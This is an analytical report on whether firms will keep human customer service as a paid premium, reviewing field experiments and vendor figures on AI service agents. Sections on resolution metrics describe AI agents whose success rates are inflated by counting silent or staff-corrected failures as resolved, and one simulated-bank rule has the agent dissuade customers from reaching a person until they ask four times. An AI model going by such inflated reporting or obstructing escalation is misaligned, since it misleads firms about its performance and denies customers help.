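# Will Firms Keep Human Customer Service as a Premium?

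## What does it mean to sell human service as a premium?

Customer service representatives take orders, explain bills, correct accounts, accept returns and listen to complaints, mostly by phone but also by chat, by email or in person. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Customer Service Representatives*, put their number in the United States at about 2.7 million in 2025, with a median wage of $21.53 an hour. Hotel front-desk clerks, order takers and bank tellers do related work under other job titles. The term "customer-facing staff" covers everyone who deals directly with customers.

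AI agents can now do much of this work. These are programs that run on a language model, converse with a customer and can act on the account, for example by issuing a refund. A firm that could automate a contact may still have a person handle it. Its customers may like dealing with people enough to pay for it, in which case human service is a better grade of product, like a business-class seat. Or the firm may keep people only where the software fails or a law requires them. These two explanations imply very different futures for the jobs, and much of the evidence people offer for the first fits the second equally well.

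### How an AI agent handles a contact

Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built a simulated bank in *τ-Knowledge* to test AI agents. The rules they wrote for the agents give a fair picture of the procedure when a customer contacts a bank about a card charge.

The agent starts by working out what the customer wants, which can be hard because customers leave things out. In one test case, a customer asks which account pays the highest referral bonus without naming a type of account, and many agents wrongly assumed credit cards. Before opening any records, the agent checks the customer's identity. The customer must correctly give two of four details (date of birth, email, phone number, address), and a name alone is not enough. The agent then looks up the accounts, searches roughly 700 internal documents for the policy that applies, and finds the tool that carries out the change. Finally, it acts,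 for example by filing a dispute or ordering a replacement card. The average task at the simulated bank requires nine or ten tool calls.

The agent also has to handle requests in the right order. The bank automatically rejects a request for a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending, so an agent that files a customer's dispute first will fail to get the limit raised. If the customer says the bank has already approved the dispute, the agent has to check the record before crediting any money.

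A contact ends when the AI agent closes it or escalates it, which means transferring the customer to a human. At the simulated bank, the agent offers a transfer when it can't handle the problem itself. If it can handle the problem but the customer still wants a person, the agent must first try to help, and the general rule permits a transfer only after the customer has asked four times. Under such a rule, the agent is expected to talk the customer out of wanting a person.

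However, escalation is often the correct ending. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), another test with simulated customers, contains 132 customer-service cases, and the agent should escalate in 34 of them. In 71 others the agent must approve or refuse a request by rule, and a correct refusal can leave a customer unhappy. In one example from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a passenger wants to change a basic economy ticket, which airline policy forbids, so the agent has to decline and propose cancelling and rebooking instead. Many contacts are far simpler. According to *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), the difficult ones tend to involve goals that depend on each other, or actions that change the customer's account.

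The usual measure of customer service is the resolution rate, the share of customer contacts that end with the problem solved and no repeat contact. Firms often use a looser measure. According to *Reporting metrics & attributes*, Fin, an AI agent sold by the software company Intercom, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves after its last answer without asking for a person or replying negatively. A customer who gives up and says nothing therefore counts as a success, although Fin separately reports how many customers come back within one, two or three days. An older measure, the containment rate, counts every contact that never reaches a human. In an account of their work together, OpenAI reports that the customer-service software firm Ada noticed a gap between the questions its platform could handle and those it actually resolved.

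OpenAI reports that its AI phone agent resolves 75% of inbound issues without human assistance. But OpenAI also warns callers on its help page, *AI phone support*, that the line cannot connect them to a live agent or start an escalation. The fact that no person joined a call therefore doesn't show that the caller got what they needed. A loose definition of "resolved" hides the AI agent's failures and makes the advantage of human service look smaller than it is.

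### Four reasons to keep people

A firm may keep human staff even when it has an AI agent that works tolerably well. The most straightforward reason would be that customers pay extra for human service. Some products have a human-service tier, a more expensive version that includes access to a person, which makes the price difference visible. Economists call the most a customer would pay for something their willingness to pay. The human premium is the extra amount a customer would pay for a service because a person provides it.

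Guests pay no surcharge for a hotel doorman, but the doorman may still earn the hotel a premium. The advertising executive Rory Sutherland coined the phrase "doorman fallacy" for the mistake of equating a job with its most visible task. *The Doorman Fallacy* (Petridis, 2026) retells the example of a hotel that installs an automatic door. The hotel saves money on opening the door but loses someone who reassured guests, kept troublemakers away, hailed taxis and signalled prestige. If those things let the hotel charge more for its rooms, the premium is part of the room rate. This is the brand reason, and it is much harder to measure than a surcharge because the hotel cannot easily tell how much of the rate is due to the doorman.

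Firms can also keep staff as a backstop for contacts that the AI agent cannot solve. Gartner (February 2026), a research firm that advises companies on technology, predicted that half of the companies that blamed AI for staff cuts would rehire for similar work by 2027, because AI was not yet mature enough to replace human expertise, empathy and judgment. The payments firm Klarna, which resumed hiring human agents after its chief executive conceded that AI had lowered quality, seems at first sight to be a backstop case. The backstop reason is distinct because the firm would earn just as much, and probably more, from software that worked.

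Finally, the law may require firms to provide a person, though liability for a chatbot's errors is easily mistaken for such a requirement. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information that its website chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares, a case that Petridis also discusses. The ruling made the airline answerable for its chatbot but did not require it to offer a human agent. Liability of this kind strengthens the backstop reason, but a firm can avoid it with an accurate chatbot, whereas a legal requirement to provide a person would apply even if the firm's AI agent never made a mistake.

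Human service is a premium only when a firm keeps it for the price or brand reason, because the person then brings in revenue that equally competent software would not. Backstop staff and legally required staff prevent losses, such as a departing customer or a fine, so the firm has an incentive to employ as few of them as it can. Better software reduces the need for backstop staff, but the firm must keep legally required staff for as long as the rule lasts.

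In practice the reasons are hard to separate, and a count of a firm's employees can't settle which one applies, because the same worker can serve several of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects some companies to keep in-house service centres to differentiate themselves from competitors, which sounds like the brand reason. But it expects them to do so particularly for complex inquiries such as refunds and insurance coverage, which sounds like the backstop.

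### Instrumental and intrinsic preference

The same ambiguity exists on the customer's side. In the disputed card charge example, one customer asks for a person because the bank's AI agent keeps misreading the transaction and rejecting the claim. This preference is instrumental, because the customer wants a person who can solve the problem better. A second customer asks for a person although the AI agent would have refunded the charge just as quickly. They may want someone to hear what happened, or may dislike talking to a machine about money. This preference is intrinsic, because the customer wants a person even when the AI does the job equally well.

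A little arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. Let *V* be what solving the problem is worth to the customer, *h* the chance that a person solves it, *a* the chance that the AI agent does, and *i* whatever the customer would pay for human contact as such. Leaving aside waiting time, the human premium is

(*h* − *a*) × *V* + *i*

Suppose, with invented figures, that the charge is $80, a person succeeds nine times in ten and the AI agent succeeds six times in ten. The first customer, for whom *i* is zero, would pay up to $24 for a person. If the bank improves its software until it also succeeds nine times in ten, that $24 falls to zero. If the second customer's *i* is $5, they would pay up to $29 before the improvement and $5 after it. So a firm can profit from selling human service today and have no product left in a few years, even if its customers' tastes don't change.

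Strictly speaking, *a* should be the customer's estimate of the AI agent's chances, which may lag behind its actual performance. Gartner (September 2026) found that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a negative experience. People who tried a poor one years ago may keep asking for a person long after the software has caught up. Their behaviour looks like an intrinsic preference, but it should weaken as they or their friends have better experiences.

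The size of *i* probably depends on the service. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* describes four studies in which Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found the strongest preference for human labour in products with symbolic value, those that express something about the buyer's beliefs or sense of belonging. A card dispute has very little symbolic value. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas calls goods and services whose value depends partly on the human who provides them the relational sector, and expects spending to shift towards it as automation makes other things cheap. Imas's examples include teachers, nurses, therapists and hospitality workers but not call-centre agents, and much of the dispute is over whether any call-centre work belongs in that sector.

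*i* also doesn't have to be positive. *Human or Robot?* (2025), a study of parcel delivery by people and by robots, cites research in which luxury customers were less keen on robots than ordinary customers were, because being served by a human let them feel superior. But it also cites a finding that people buying something embarrassing, such as medicine for a sexual disease, preferred the robot because they felt less judged. Someone disputing a charge from a website they are embarrassed to have used may well pay to avoid a person.

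### What customers say and what they buy

Most of the evidence that customers want human service comes from surveys, which measure stated preference, or what people say they would choose. This can differ widely from revealed preference, which is what they choose when money or time is at stake. In August 2026, Gartner reported that 87% of customers said firms using generative AI must offer access to a human agent, but they had no price to consider.

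There are other reasons why a majority like that does not show that human service sells. The question was about access, and people value access to many things they rarely use, such as a theatre's fire exit. The answer also doesn't show whether people value human service for itself or only as a way to get their problem solved. When Gartner asked customers who were unwilling to deal with AI what might change their minds, the most common response was the ability to switch to a person if needed, which suggests they want a fallback more than human contact. People also choose a credit card by its fee and rewards and find out how well it handles disputes months later, if ever, so a customer can want good human service without ever having chosen a bank for it.

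A firm can sell human service as a premium even if most customers don't want it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many customers would pay, how much they would pay, and what the staff cost. If one customer in twenty would pay $10 a month, a human-service tier may be a good business, even though a survey would show overwhelming indifference. There is no premium to sell if nine in ten prefer a person but none would pay extra.

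Revealed preference can also mislead. Customers who pick an AI agent over a forty-minute queue for a person reveal something about their willingness to wait, and those who pick a person because the AI agent doesn't work reveal only an instrumental preference for human service. To isolate the intrinsic preference, a researcher has to hold quality constant and change only what the buyer knows about who is providing the service.

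*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether buyers of computer games value human design for its own sake. Participants paid real money for games designed either by a person working with an AI or by an AI alone, under a payment rule that made it worthwhile to state their true willingness to pay. Only some buyers knew which kind of game they were getting. If buyers valued human design for its own sake, those who knew should have paid relatively more for the human-designed games. Buyers paid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did, and the difference between these two premiums is well within chance. This is decent evidence against an intrinsic premium for games, but it transfers only loosely to service, because a player never meets a game's designer, while the conversation is most of what a caller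 to a bank experiences.

### Evidence that would count

The best evidence for a premium in customer service would come from a firm that offered both a person and an AI agent, with the same resolution rate and wait, and charged extra for the person. If a steady share of customers kept paying, that would show an intrinsic preference for human service. Where there is no surcharge, the brand reason would be supported if a firm removed staff from some branches or phone lines and customers left or refused to pay the old prices, even though resolution rates held up. The premium view would also be stronger if human-service tiers kept selling at a profit after the AI agents in the lower tiers had improved.

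The premium view would be in doubt if the share of customers asking for a person fell each time the AI agent's resolution rate rose, or if customers who learned that they had been talking to software stayed just as satisfied and loyal. It would also be weaker if the firms that kept people used them mainly for escalated contacts, or only where a law requires them. Rehiring after a failed automation is weak evidence for a premium, though it is often counted in favour of one, because a firm whose customers cared only about getting their refund would rehire too.

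## How well does AI customer service perform against people?

The instrumental part of the human premium depends on the gap between *h*, the chance that a person solves the customer's problem, and *a*, the chance that an AI agent does. Companies publish many figures for *a*, few for *h*, and hardly any that measure both on the same kind of contact. Field experiments provide the best comparisons because the firm randomly chooses which workers or customers get the AI. The most informative one on customer service took place on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform.

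### The Taobao experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that Alibaba ran on its shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups, who handled 680,676 chats that month. Nobody had the AI agent for the first two weeks. From 15 August, 302 workers had it and 345 did not, so the researchers could compare how much each group's results changed.

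Software sorted each incoming chat as AI-eligible if it concerned a standard problem that the AI agent could in principle settle alone, and as AI-ineligible otherwise. Under 10% of Taobao's chats were AI-eligible at the time, and in the experiment the share was 5.8%. Workers in the control group handled both kinds of chat without the AI agent. Workers with the AI agent supervised it on the eligible chats while handling the ineligible ones themselves. A monitoring algorithm called the supervisor in when it detected a chat going wrong, and supervisors could also choose to step in. Once a supervisor stepped in, they finished the chat themselves.

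Among AI-eligible chats, those in the group with Taobao's AI agent were about 15% shorter and rated 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale, on which the average chat scored about 3.6. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days was 2.3 percentage points higher. This difference was not statistically significant when the researchers grouped the data by day, but it was when they grouped it by hour, so the AI agent may have solved slightly fewer problems. These figures are for an AI agent with human backup, and the software alone would presumably have done worse.

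The AI-ineligible chats, which the AI agent didn't handle, improved slightly. They became about 2% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. Taobao's workers usually handle about three chats at once, and those with the AI agent switched away from their difficult chats less often. Because 94% of chats were ineligible, the small gain on them roughly cancelled the loss on the eligible ones. Across all chats, service became 3% faster, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts.

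### Why people rescued technical failures but not angry customers

The researchers then matched each of the 11,069 chats that the AI agent had started with a similar chat that a control worker had handled alone. The AI agent finished 35% of its chats without help. The others were escalated, and their results depended heavily on the reason for escalation.

| How the chat went | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contact within 7 days | Rating (1 to 5) |
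|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | no clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Algorithm flagged a technical problem | 44% | 21% longer | no clear change | no clear change |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 12% | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| Algorithm flagged an upset customer | 9% | 50% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |

Wang and colleagues report their logarithmic estimates as percentages without converting them, which distorts the larger ones. They give 64.6% for the chats that the AI agent finished alone, but the exact conversion is about 48%.

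A technical escalation happens when the customer asks for something the AI agent cannot do. This tends to become clear early in the chat, while the customer is still fairly calm. The worker then solves the problem as they normally would and earns a normal rating. Starting with the AI takes some extra time but does not measurably reduce quality.

An emotional escalation happens when the algorithm detects that the customer is frustrated or doubts the service, usually after a series of fruitless exchanges. The workers who took over these chats also tried less hard. They sent 8.9 messages on average, against 10.0 after a technical escalation, and did less to gather information and propose solutions, though their messages were just as empathetic. The researchers compare the lower effort to learned helplessness, the tendency to stop trying when effort seems pointless. Pay may have contributed.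 Alibaba paid workers by volume for AI-eligible chats and added a quality bonus only for other chats, so workers had little to gain from winning back a furious customer. But the same pay rule covered technical escalations, so it can't explain the whole difference.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much harm the AI agent did to these customers. The researchers matched chats on what they knew about the customer, the worker and the issue, but could not match on how easily a customer gets angry. Some customers who lost their temper with the AI agent would have lost it with a person too. The 0.41-point fall across all eligible chats doesn't have this problem, because it is based on the random assignment.

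Supervisors who stepped in before the algorithm called them did better than those who waited, which suggests that the timing of escalation matters a great deal. Under a rule like the one at the simulated bank, where the AI agent transfers a customer only after four requests, many customers would reach staff in the same state as those Taobao's workers failed to recover.

The chats that the AI agent finished alone are the most relevant to the human premium. These customers were no more likely to come back than customers whom a person had served, and their chats took about half as long, yet they rated the service 0.86 points lower. The researchers attribute this to the AI agent's manner. If they are right, a better-mannered model could close much of the gap, but if customers disliked dealing with software itself, the gap reflects an intrinsic preference and would remain. We can't tell which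 explanation is right from ratings alone, and customers rated only about one chat in six.

### AI as the worker's assistant

A firm can also keep a person in the conversation and use AI to help them. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study at Alibaba, tested an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Only the worker saw the suggestions, and could send them with one click, edit them or ignore them. The experiment ran for four weeks in January and February 2024 with 5,940 workers who had been in the job for less than a year.

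Workers with access used the suggestions in 21.5% of their chats. They identified the customer's issue 7.9% faster, and whole chats became 1.1% shorter. Ratings rose by 0.04 points. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within three days did not change, probably because Alibaba's rules fix what a worker may offer, such as a refund or an exchange, and the assistant gave workers no additional authority.

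The effects behind these averages differed widely between workers. The researchers ranked workers by their ratings from the previous four weeks. In the bottom fifth, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points and shortened chats by 5.7%. These workers were slow to diagnose problems and propose solutions, and the assistant helped them with both. In the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and repeat contacts rose by 0.9 points.

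The best workers also identified issues faster, but they had less to gain, and they seem to have used the time they saved to start on other customers. When they used the assistant, their replies were 9% slower and they spent about 27% more time away from the chat, although the evidence for the 27% figure is weak. The delays came in the later stages of the chat, after the assistant's work was done. Total chat time did not change significantly.

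The estimated effect on ratings may be too large. Each worker had only about thirty ratings in the weeks that determined the ranking, so some of the bottom fifth had been unlucky and would have improved without the assistant. A comparison with workers who lacked the assistant should remove that improvement from the estimate. Yet the estimated gain of 0.81 is almost identical to the full rise in the treated workers' ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98, which implies that their average rating would not have risen without the assistant.

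An earlier experiment in a different setting also found that novices gained most, which makes the direction of the effect more believable. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard worked with an American meal-delivery company that gave its chat staff an AI assistant in 2021. *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* reports that the company randomised the date on which each worker got the assistant, and that customers did not know AI was involved. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes the effects on customers and summarises data from 138 workers and more than 250,000 conversations. Workers with the assistant replied 22% faster and sent more messages, and their messages scored higher for empathy. The researchers estimated that reply times would fall by about 70% for a brand-new worker. Access to the assistant was equivalent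 to nearly five months of experience.

The benefits depended on why the customer got in touch. When customers wanted to cancel a subscription, the assistant helped workers find out why and suggest alternatives, and customers' mood improved noticeably. When customers were repeating an earlier complaint, their mood barely improved. Those complaints came from problems in the company's operations, such as repeated late deliveries, that a kinder message does not fix.

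Fast replies could even backfire. When customers reached a worker only after an automated bot had failed them, a very quick reply made them suspect that they were still talking to the bot. Slower replies improved their mood. These customers valued a person's help less because they didn't believe it came from a person.

AI can also train staff without taking part in the conversation. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Montizaan, Özgül and colleagues, 2025) studied a financial services company that used AI feedback on calls to guide staff training. Handling time fell by 10%, and customer satisfaction rose slightly.

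This means *h* is rising along with *a*, at least in speed and manner, so a firm that keeps people can offer better service than before. But the assistants mostly bring weak workers closer to strong ones. A firm that charges more for human service would presumably staff it with its best people, and the Alibaba study gives no evidence that an assistant makes them better.

### Sales and debt collection

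In the newest evidence, AI comes closest to matching people in selling by chat. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a randomised trial from May to September 2026 that included 20 websites with staffed live chat, among them hotels and furniture shops. Some visitors could chat with one of 59 human sellers, and others with an AI agent called Javo that introduced itself as an AI. Of the visitors who started a chat, 11.26% went on to order, book or become a sales lead with the AI agent and 11.20% with a person. Satisfaction was 4.42 out of 5 with the AI agent and 4.43 with a person. A conversation cost $0.06 with the AI agent and $3.40 with a person.

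Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and nobody independent reviewed the statistics. Visitors who chose to chat with an AI may also have differed from those who chose to chat with a person. The results are consistent with the AI agent selling anywhere from 5% less than people to 6% more. Matching people also took special training on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Across the trial's 100 websites, Javo converted 21.6% more of the visitors it talked to than GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, did with the same tools and instructions, though GPT-5.2 is several generations old.

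People did much better than AI at debt collection, where, unlike in sales, the caller asks for something the customer would rather not give. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that used both human and AI callers. The lender left nearly all overdue debts of up to 300 yuan, about $42, to AI callers permanently and passed larger ones to people within six days. A comparison of debts just above and just below that cutoff showed that AI callers had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount after a month and were still about 5 points behind after a year.

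In a separate randomised test on larger debts, AI callers handled half of the cases for the first five days before people took over, while people handled the other half from the start. The AI callers were 12 points behind by day five. The gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30 but barely narrowed over the next eleven months. Borrowers first called by an AI were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each later payment.

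Part of this gap reflects old technology. The AI callers date from around 2021, before today's language models. They made fewer calls than human callers, and their conversations were 31 seconds shorter on average. But even on the first call that a borrower answered, 21 percentage points fewer borrowers promised to pay an AI caller than a human one, and those who did were less likely to keep the promise. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. If so, better software would not fully close the gap.

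Human debt collectors' advantage over AI gives firms a reason to keep them, but not as a premium service, because no borrower would pay extra for a more persuasive collector. Firms could have the same reason to use people when they want a customer to stay or accept a smaller refund. In such contacts, people are valuable to the firm because customers find them harder to refuse.

There is much less evidence on voice agents in ordinary customer service. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) repeats a market-research website's claim, made without a comparison group, that a telecoms firm cut its call times by 35% and raised satisfaction by 30%. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran a large field experiment on a voice agent, but it was for job interviews rather than customer service.

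### What AI agents resolve in late 2026

Taobao's figures reflect the technology of 2024, when its AI agent was eligible for 5.8% of chats and finished 35% of those, or about 2% of the total. Companies now report far higher shares. Intercom put the average resolution rate of its agent, Fin, at 67% in about March 2026, across more than 7,000 customer service teams. The average was 51% when Intercom launched an earlier version, according to its *Meet Fin 2*. The company says the rate has risen by about one point every month, even as Fin has taken on harder questions. At that pace it would reach the mid-seventies by the end of 2026. A guide by the software vendor Fini cites a Salesforce statement that Fin now resolves 76% on average, but that figure is second-hand.

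Intercom's own support desk does better still, automating 81% of its customer service, up from just over 25% at the start, according to the company's *Transformation in action*. The team began with common requests for information, then gave Fin, its AI agent, deeper documentation and finally let it act on customers' accounts. Intercom is an unusually favourable case because it both builds the AI agent and writes the documentation. OpenAI's 75% for its phone line comes from a similarly favourable case.

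### Why "handled" overstates "solved"

These percentages don't estimate *a*, because most of them count some unsolved contacts as solved. Intercom calls one of Fin's resolutions confirmed when the customer says something like "that helped", and assumed when the customer leaves without saying whether the problem was solved. On Intercom's user forum, one business reported that the confirmed share of its resolutions had risen from 15% to almost 30% after it improved the material Fin draws on, with the rest still assumed.

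An AI agent's wrong answer can be recorded as a success if the customer doesn't ask for further help, even when a person solved the problem. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a forum user called bosbeest described staff who noticed that Intercom's AI agent, Fin, had answered wrongly and corrected the answer before the customer could ask for a person. The conversation still counted as resolved, and Intercom charged for it. In another thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, Intercom withdrew an earlier statement that a reply from staff would cancel the resolution. The customer has to ask for further help to cancel it.

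In a hypothetical example, a firm counts 67 of 100 contacts as resolved by its AI agent. Customers confirmed 25 of these, and the firm assumed the other 42 were resolved because the customers didn't reply. If a quarter of those 42 customers left without a solution, the AI agent solved about 56 problems. If half did, it solved 46.

Other firms count resolutions differently. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* counts a conversation as resolved only if it has been inactive for 72 hours and a separate AI check confirms that the answer was relevant. This excludes some failures, although a relevant answer can still leave the problem unsolved. Containment is a looser measure, because it also counts callers who give up and hang up. An article in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) claims that voice AI agents have containment rates above 97%, on a par with the best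 human agents.

The comparison also depends on which contacts each side handles. An AI agent that receives only standard questions will have a high success rate, and the staff who receive everything else will look slow and unsuccessful beside it, even if they would have done better on the standard questions. Both rates are accurate, but comparing them doesn't show who is better at the job.

Human agents also leave many problems unsolved. On Taobao, where staff handled nearly all chats, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. Many of those customers must have left the first chat quietly, and their chats would have counted as resolved under Fin's rule. A 67% resolution rate therefore does not mean that AI does 33 points worse than a person. When Taobao applied the same test to staff and to an AI agent with human backup, the AI agent was at most a couple of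 points behind.

### Which contacts still go better with a person

People keep a clear advantage on problems that have no standard procedure, because someone has to work out what happened and decide what would be fair. Most of Taobao's chats in 2024 involved such problems. Fewer contacts do each year, and the rise in Fin's average suggests that people's advantage is shrinking and lies mostly in getting problems solved.

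Upset customers also do better with a person, if the person steps in early. On Taobao, late handoffs to a person failed, so a firm gains little by holding staff in reserve until a customer is furious. It would do better to send upset customers to a person at the start, for example when they have already complained once, or to train its monitoring software to detect annoyance sooner.

At the meal-delivery company, workers with an AI assistant wrote warmer replies to customers with repeat complaints but hardly improved their mood. A worker who can send a replacement or change the delivery arrangements helps these customers more than one who can only apologise. A firm could give an AI agent the same powers, though it might hesitate to let software spend its money on unusual cases.

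The evidence favours people when the firm wants a commitment from the customer, as in debt collection, though it comes from AI callers of about 2021. For product questions before a purchase, the best current evidence shows no difference in sales. For routine requests about existing orders on Taobao, people had no clear advantage in solving the problem and took about twice as long, but customers were happier with them.

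## Given a free choice, do customers pick a person or an AI?

Alibaba's software decided which Taobao chats its AI agent handled, so the customers who rated the agent below a person had not asked for it. Most firms automate in a similar way, so their records show how customers react to AI agents but not whether they would choose one over a person. Testing that requires offering customers both options at the same price.

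### Customers who bring their own AI

In a Gartner survey of 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026, 87% said that access to a human agent is essential. Half said that generative AI made their dealings with companies easier, so at least 37% gave both answers. These customers don't object to AI service, but they want to be able to reach a person.

Many customers now use general AI tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini for customer service. In their most recent service interaction, customers were about three times as likely to use one of these tools as the company's own chatbot. This changes which problems reach the company. ChatGPT can explain a fee or how to reset a router, but it normally can't see the customer's account or issue a refund. Gartner found that customers still go to the company for transactions, account information and complex problems.

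As an invented example, suppose 100 customers each have a problem, and 40 of the problems need a person. If customers' own AI tools settle 40 of the 60 easy ones, only 60 customers contact the company, and 40 of them need a person. The share of contacts that need a person has risen from 40% to 67%, although the company needs no more staff and customers' preferences haven't changed. A company could easily mistake this for a growing preference for human service.

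Customers may also trust their own AI more than the company's. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) cites experiments by Castelo and colleagues in which customers disliked service bots because they saw them as a way to cut costs at the customer's expense. Customers are less likely to suspect this of ChatGPT, since they chose it themselves. According to survey data in *How banks can stay ahead on financial advice in the AI era* (Ni, 2026), consumers now trust outside AI tools nearly as much as their own bank. Some customers who ask for a person may therefore be avoiding the company's AI rather than AI in general.

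### Do people avoid the software or the risk of failure?

To find out why customers avoid chatbots that would save them time, Kagan and colleagues first asked 400 people to recall a recent contact with a chatbot or a live agent. Between 77% and 79% of chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with 24% to 33% of those who dealt with a live agent. But chatbots had solved the problem for only 34% to 42% of their users, compared with 79% to 87% for live agents. Chatbot users therefore often got a quick response that didn't solve their problem, and still faced a wait for a person.

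A customer might avoid that first step because it is software, because they dislike being passed on, or because they can't tell how long the whole process will take. The main experiment separated these reasons. Participants chose repeatedly between two channels. One had a queue followed by certain success. The other had no queue for its first stage, but that stage could fail, and the participant then had to queue for a second. Both channels paid the same, but participants had to sit through three of their choices in real time, so choosing the slower channel meant a longer wait.

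| Condition | Labels "live agent" and "chatbot"? | Number of stages in the chatbot channel | Possible reasons to avoid that channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, no uncertainty | No | Always two | Being passed on |
| No labels, uncertainty | No | One or two | Being passed on; uncertainty |
| Labels and uncertainty | Yes | One or two | Being passed on; uncertainty; dislike of software |

In a typical decision from the version with short waits, the live agent takes 40 seconds, 20 in the queue and 20 in service. The chatbot takes 20 seconds but fails half the time, and each failure adds 40 seconds, so it also averages 40. The researchers then varied the chatbot's speed, its success rate and the queue after a failure. In each set of eleven decisions, the chatbot channel was faster on average in five, slower in five and tied in one. Someone who cared only about average time would therefore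 choose the chatbot about 5.5 times.

Participants chose the chatbot channel less often than that even without labels or uncertainty, about 4.5 times when waits were short and 4.3 times when waits were twice as long. Uncertainty reduced its use considerably further. Labeling the channel a chatbot made no measurable difference when waits were short. It reduced use when waits were long, though the evidence is borderline. Most of the reluctance therefore had nothing to do with AI. A human receptionist who failed as often and passed people on to the same queue should put them off nearly as much.

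In two smaller tests, the channels differed only in their labels and pictures. In the first, 56 of 113 people chose the live agent, and in the second, 49 of 100 did. Together, these results are consistent with a true share from about 43% to 56%. They rule out a strong preference either way, but not one of a few points for people.

These tests are evidence that the intrinsic preference for a person is small, but their "live agent" was only a label on a screen. When Kagan and colleagues had research assistants chat with participants in the live-agent channel, participants avoided the chatbot slightly more. The tasks also gave participants no reason to want sympathy. A customer upset about a lost parcel might well value a person more than someone waiting for a timer to run out does.

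Kagan and colleagues also tested ways to increase chatbot use. Showing people the average total time for each channel raised it by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long. When waits were short, people were more willing to use a chatbot that told them when it could not help than one that always offered an answer. People also started with the chatbot more often when the wait for a person after a failure was shorter. The researchers estimated that a firm could cut staffing costs by up to 15% by giving customers the chatbot had failed a slightly shorter queue than everyone else. A firm that tries to save money by making its human agents hard to reach may therefore be discouraging customers from trying its AI.

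### Why most job applicants chose the AI

The largest experiment to offer a free choice was in job interviews. Between March and June 2025, the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Eligible applicants were randomly assigned to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between them (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025, *Voice AI in Firms*). The voice agent disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI. Of the roughly 13,000 applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI.

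Part of that majority reflects how PSG offered the choice. The AI could interview people at any time, even straight after the invitation, while recruiters had to find a slot. Remote applicants who didn't answer the invitation in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and then asked them to choose. Of the remote applicants, 82% chose the AI, compared with 69% of those who came to a recruitment site, where a recruiter asked them. The lower figure is probably closer to a neutral choice, although the AI may still have been quicker.

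Enthusiasm for AI explains only a little of the result. In a follow-up survey, 77% of people who expected AI to be good for them at work had chosen the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected it to be bad for them. Applicants interviewed by the AI were about as likely to recommend the firm to a friend as those who spoke to a recruiter (8.97 against 8.84 out of 10), though they found the conversation less natural. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended, but the firm had no role in the analysis.

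Job applicants differ from customers in several ways, most of which make applicants more likely to choose the AI. An applicant is being judged and will pick the interviewer with whom they expect to look stronger, while a bank customer disputing a charge is not trying to impress anyone. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up project by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi that treats the applicant's choice as strategic in this sense. Applicants who chose the AI had averaged 3.14 out of 6 on the language test, against 3.37 for those who chose a recruiter. Some who chose the AI may have hoped it would be less demanding.

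The applicants also gave up less by choosing the AI than a customer would. They were choosing only who would ask the questions, because a human recruiter reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision, and the AI told them so. When an AI agent refuses a customer's request, that decision may be final.

Job applicants and customers also want different things from the conversation. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* suggests that applicants chose the AI because it was convenient, its interviews were more standardised and it seemed fairer. Among survey respondents, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a recruiter. But a customer who wants a late fee waived is often hoping for an exception to standard treatment, and a person may seem easier to persuade.

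For these reasons, 78% is not a forecast for customer service, but it does show that most people will give up a human conversation when the AI is convenient and can do the whole task, and a person still makes the decision.

### Embarrassment and status

*Human or Robot?* records the choices people made at 32 Chinese universities, where they could pay for either a courier or a robot to bring a parcel from the campus pick-up station. Robots carried 57% of the 241,517 parcels delivered in 2024.

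The overall share is a poor measure of taste, because fees differed between stations and people were sensitive to them. When one station cut the courier's fee from 2 yuan to 1 (a difference of about 14 US cents), the probability of choosing the robot fell by 27 percentage points. Comparing choices by parcel contents is more informative. With fees and delivery times held constant, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to choose the robot for condoms, sex toys or lingerie than for other goods. The effect persisted when the researchers compared parcels ordered by the same customer, so it isn't just that people who buy these goods tend to like robots.

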